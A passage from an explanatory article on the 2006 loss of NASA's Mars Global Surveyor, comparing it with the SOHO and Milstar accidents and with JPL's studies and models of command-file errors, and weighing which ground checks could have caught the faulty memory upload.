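According to the abstract of NASA's *Lessons Learned*, the board made ten key recommendations, which the abstract does not list. JPL's April 2007 press release gives two examples: reviewing all non-routine changes to stored data more thoroughly before upload, and evaluating contingency modes for the risk of overheating. In the same release, Fuk Li, JPL's Mars programme manager, promised "an end-to-end review of all our missions". Scientific American reported that project teams were deciding whether to change how they operated their spacecraft. The abstract of *Lessons Learned*, published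 that September, mentions no results from these reviews.

### Whether smaller budgets and staff contributed

The board found no direct evidence that budget and staff cuts caused the loss, but it judged that such cuts "can inherently increase risk" for missions in general.

Cuts that took effect with the fourth extension could not have caused the faulty upload, because the extension began about three months after it. Earlier cuts could have, but their effect would be hard to trace. If a smaller team stops having a second person read each command, there is no record of the mistakes that person would have caught.

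Another case for comparison is the Solar and Heliospheric Observatory (SOHO), a joint European and American spacecraft that watches the Sun. Its operators lost contact with it on 25 June 1998, weeks after its extended mission began. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined SOHO and four other space accidents. She traced the loss of contact partly to procedures that the operators had changed to cut costs, reduce interruptions to science and spare the gyroscopes.

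According to the NASA/ESA investigation report (1998), SOHO's safe mode relied on a gyroscope called Gyro A to control the spacecraft's roll. The operators modified a command procedure so that it could shut Gyro A down after a calibration. The person who made the change did not know that the procedure also had to enable an onboard function that restarts Gyro A in safe mode. A separate error then made Gyro B report twenty times the true roll rate, which triggered safe mode. The operators corrected Gyro B but did not notice that Gyro A had stopped. When Gyro B later correctly showed the spacecraft rolling while Gyro A showed zero, the operators concluded that Gyro B was faulty and switched it off. The spacecraft went out of control, and engineers took about four months to restore communications.

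On both SOHO and Mars Global Surveyor, a change made on the ground damaged something that the protective mode needed, and the damage did no harm until the spacecraft entered that mode. Neither team had a process that caught the mistake. On SOHO, nobody outside the team reviewed the new procedures, and the simulator used to verify them lacked some of the software changes already made on the spacecraft.

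The evidence on staffing is much stronger for SOHO. The NASA/ESA board found that the core team was trying to follow a compressed schedule without extra people. NASA's operations director spent less than 10 per cent of his time on the mission, and the person in that post had changed five times. As people left, their replacements had fewer chances to train, and the team had no time for videotaped sessions that could have helped. NASA's *SOHO Re-Certification Board Conclusions and Recommendations* (1998) called for stronger management and more staff.

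SOHO therefore supports the general judgement that thin staffing raises risk, but it cannot supply the missing evidence about Mars Global Surveyor. Mars Global Surveyor's team followed its procedures, whereas SOHO's operators skipped checks in their own script and started recovery almost at once, although the safe mode gave them at least 48 hours to think. Leveson's cases are also all accidents, with no thinly staffed missions that continued safely for comparison.

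Leveson noted that SOHO's operations group had no mission assurance manager, whereas JPL and Lockheed Martin each had someone in charge of operations assurance for Mars Global Surveyor. *Mission Operations Assurance* (Faris, 2009) describes JPL's rule that every mission it manages must have such a manager until the end of its last extension, a lesson JPL drew from the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999. The manager's duties include assessing whether the team's training is adequate, yet the board still found uneven training on Mars Global Surveyor, and having someone in the role did not ensure that anyone checked a memory address.

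### Earlier command errors

JPL knew long before 2006 that spacecraft operators make mistakes. *Analyzing human errors in flight mission operations* covers 1,580 anomaly reports from the Voyager and Magellan missions between 1977 and 1991 and classifies 38 per cent of the errors as human.

NASA had a more specific warning in 1997, when Mars Global Surveyor repeated an engine burn because of incompatible software versions. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Aerobraking Extra Burn Anomaly (1997)* (1998) called for better notice of changes to ground software and for uplinked sequences to match the spacecraft's memory partitions, the areas of memory set aside for particular uses. The 2006 error involved a wrong address instead, but in both cases ground teams sent something that did not fit what was in the spacecraft's memory.

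A run of command errors on Mars Global Surveyor, Stardust, Mars Odyssey and Genesis led JPL to review its whole process for sending commands. According to NASA's *Uplink Command Errors (A Cornerstone Lesson)* (2005), which records this 2002 lesson, JPL carried out nine recommendations and the error rate fell on later missions. The two most important recommendations were to give each command a unique and clear identifier and to train flight teams periodically in command processes.

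Both recommendations are relevant to the June upload. A memory address alone is a poor identifier. The board was still finding gaps in training five years after the review. The reported improvement was on later missions, so it is not evidence that commanding became safer on Mars Global Surveyor.

### How a small error rate adds up

JPL calls a mistake like the June upload a command file error. *Managing the Risk of Command File Errors* (Meshkat and Bryant, 2013) defines it as an error in a file sent to a spacecraft, an error in preparing or delivering one, or the omission of a file that operators should have sent. The mistake counts even if it does no harm.

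In *The Art & Science of Managing Command File Errors*, presented in 2014, Leila Meshkat described a way for JPL's managers to judge whether their error rates were normal. She used a binomial model, which treats each command file as a separate trial with a fixed chance of error, and raised that chance by 50 per cent for months of unfamiliar work. Her presentation covers JPL missions in general and does not mention Mars Global Surveyor.

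Meshkat compared the model with monthly records from flight projects. The number of errors correlated with the number of files at 0.57 and with novelty at 0.53, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Months with more files also tended to have more novelty, with a correlation of 0.58, so the two effects overlap. Together, the number of files and novelty explained about 40 per cent of the variation in errors.

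If p is the chance of an error in one file and n is the number of files, the chance of at least one error is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

In a separate model by Meshkat, p is 0.78 per cent for a mission cruising between major events. Raising that by half for a novel month gives 1.17 per cent.

| Files in the month | Chance of an error, ordinary month | Chance of an error, novel month |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5% | 11.1% |
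| 30 | 20.9% | 29.7% |
| 90 | 50.6% | 65.3% |

Mars Global Surveyor's operators sent about three files a day in the mission's first five years, or 90 a month. At the ordinary error rate, a team sending that many files would have an even chance of making at least one error each month and could expect eight or nine in a year. If a check caught nine errors in ten, there would still be a 57 per cent chance that at least one got through during the year. A second check, equally good and fully independent, would cut that chance to about 8 per cent.

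These figures are illustrative, and Mars Global Surveyor's own error rate may have been quite different. Real errors also cluster, since one outdated list of addresses can spoil several files. But the arithmetic shows why care alone is not enough, even when nearly every file is correct.

Meshkat also cautioned, based on one sample project, that a long period without errors might mean only that the team was sending few commands and repeating familiar ones. A lack of errors late in a mission is therefore weak evidence that its procedures are sound.

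Her model could miss this kind of error. It rates the novelty of a whole month, and she found that files with more commands were slightly more prone to error. A short correction in an otherwise ordinary month would look safe by both measures, even if it used a direct memory command. But her study of technical causes supports the board's emphasis on procedures. Of the fifteen factors she compared, the usefulness of procedures had the most room for improvement.

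### Four possible checks

Mars Global Surveyor had three problems: a corrupted array limit, a corrupted antenna angle and a contingency orientation that could overheat a battery. The table shows which of these each check would probably have exposed if done well.

| Check | Array limit | Antenna angle | Battery in sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated analysis of program code | No | No | No |
| Independent review of the address before sending | Yes | Yes | No |
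| Full memory readout after the upload | Yes | Yes | No |
| Simulation of contingency mode with the values on board | Only if an array reaches the limit | Yes | Only with a stuck array and a model of heating |

Even a perfect analysis of the flight software would have missed the June error, which was in an operator's command. In 2006 Gerard Holzmann, manager of JPL's Laboratory for Reliable Software, proposed ten rules for writing critical programs. Each rule had to relate clearly to a risk and allow people to verify compliance. NASA Spinoff reports that JPL then funded GrammaTech to add the rules to its code-checking tool, CodeSonar, and that the commercial version included them from 2008.

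In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop (2024) classified 55 incidents and put Mars Global Surveyor under "code/logic", although her own description blames an "erroneous command". She put the Viking 1 lander, lost in much the same way, under command input. The category matters because she recommends more testing and peer review for code errors, but validation and better procedures for command errors.

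Programmers can still write software that guards against bad data. Leveson notes that software often lacks basic safety practices, such as checking whether inputs and internal values are reasonable, and Prokop advises validating mission data before each use. In the invented example of the one-word slip, a rule that no array limit may exceed 360 degrees would have rejected the new limit of about 614,410. A similar rule would have accepted the corrupted antenna angle of 61 degrees, which was wrong but possible.

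**Reviewing the address.** A second engineer could have looked up the address in a current memory map to see what was stored there. Of the four checks, this one would have taken the least effort, and it was the only one that could have caught the error before anything on the spacecraft changed. It is close to what the board recommended for non-routine changes.

The reviewer has to work independently, because two people who consult the same outdated list will agree on the same wrong address. Leveson describes an even weaker review for the 1999 launch of a Milstar satellite, which ended up in a useless orbit because an engineer had entered a wrong constant. The quality assurance staff checked that the form listing the constants had all its signatures, but not that the constants were right.

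Prokop suggests two-stage commanding, in which the operator must acknowledge what a critical command will do before sending it. For a memory write, the ground software would have to translate the address into a name, so that the operator would see "solar array limit" instead of the expected "antenna angle".

Reading the spacecraft's memory back after the upload could have caught the error if the team had compared the whole memory with what should have been there, or at least checked the antenna angle at its proper address. Reading back only the addresses the team had written to would have missed the error, because they held exactly the values it had sent.

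The team had already used a full readout to find the original mismatch. If Holzmann's account of the slip is right, checking another after the June upload would have shown that the antenna angle was still wrong and that a neighbouring value had changed. The board did not report whether the team made this check. A readout is also a useful addition to an address review because it can reveal a mistake even when both engineers trusted the same bad list.

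Engineers could have loaded the values from the spacecraft into a simulator and triggered contingency mode. The simulated dish would have immediately turned away from Earth. They could more easily have missed the problem with the array limit, since a test would reveal it only if it drove an array far enough.

To catch the error, a test would have to use the real values. Before the Milstar launch, engineers tested the rocket's software with default constants, so they never tested the wrong constant that the rocket would use in flight. Their test equipment could have used the real values, but after years of company mergers the engineers no longer knew that.

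Of the four checks, only simulation could have exposed the danger to the battery, and only if someone had chosen a stuck array as the test case and included battery heating in the model. Leveson warns that after an accident it is always easy to name the right test but hard to show that anyone would have chosen it beforehand. That objection is strong for the battery, which had come through several earlier episodes of contingency mode unharmed, but much weaker for the antenna. The team was changing the antenna's angle for contingency mode, so running that mode with the new value was an obvious test.
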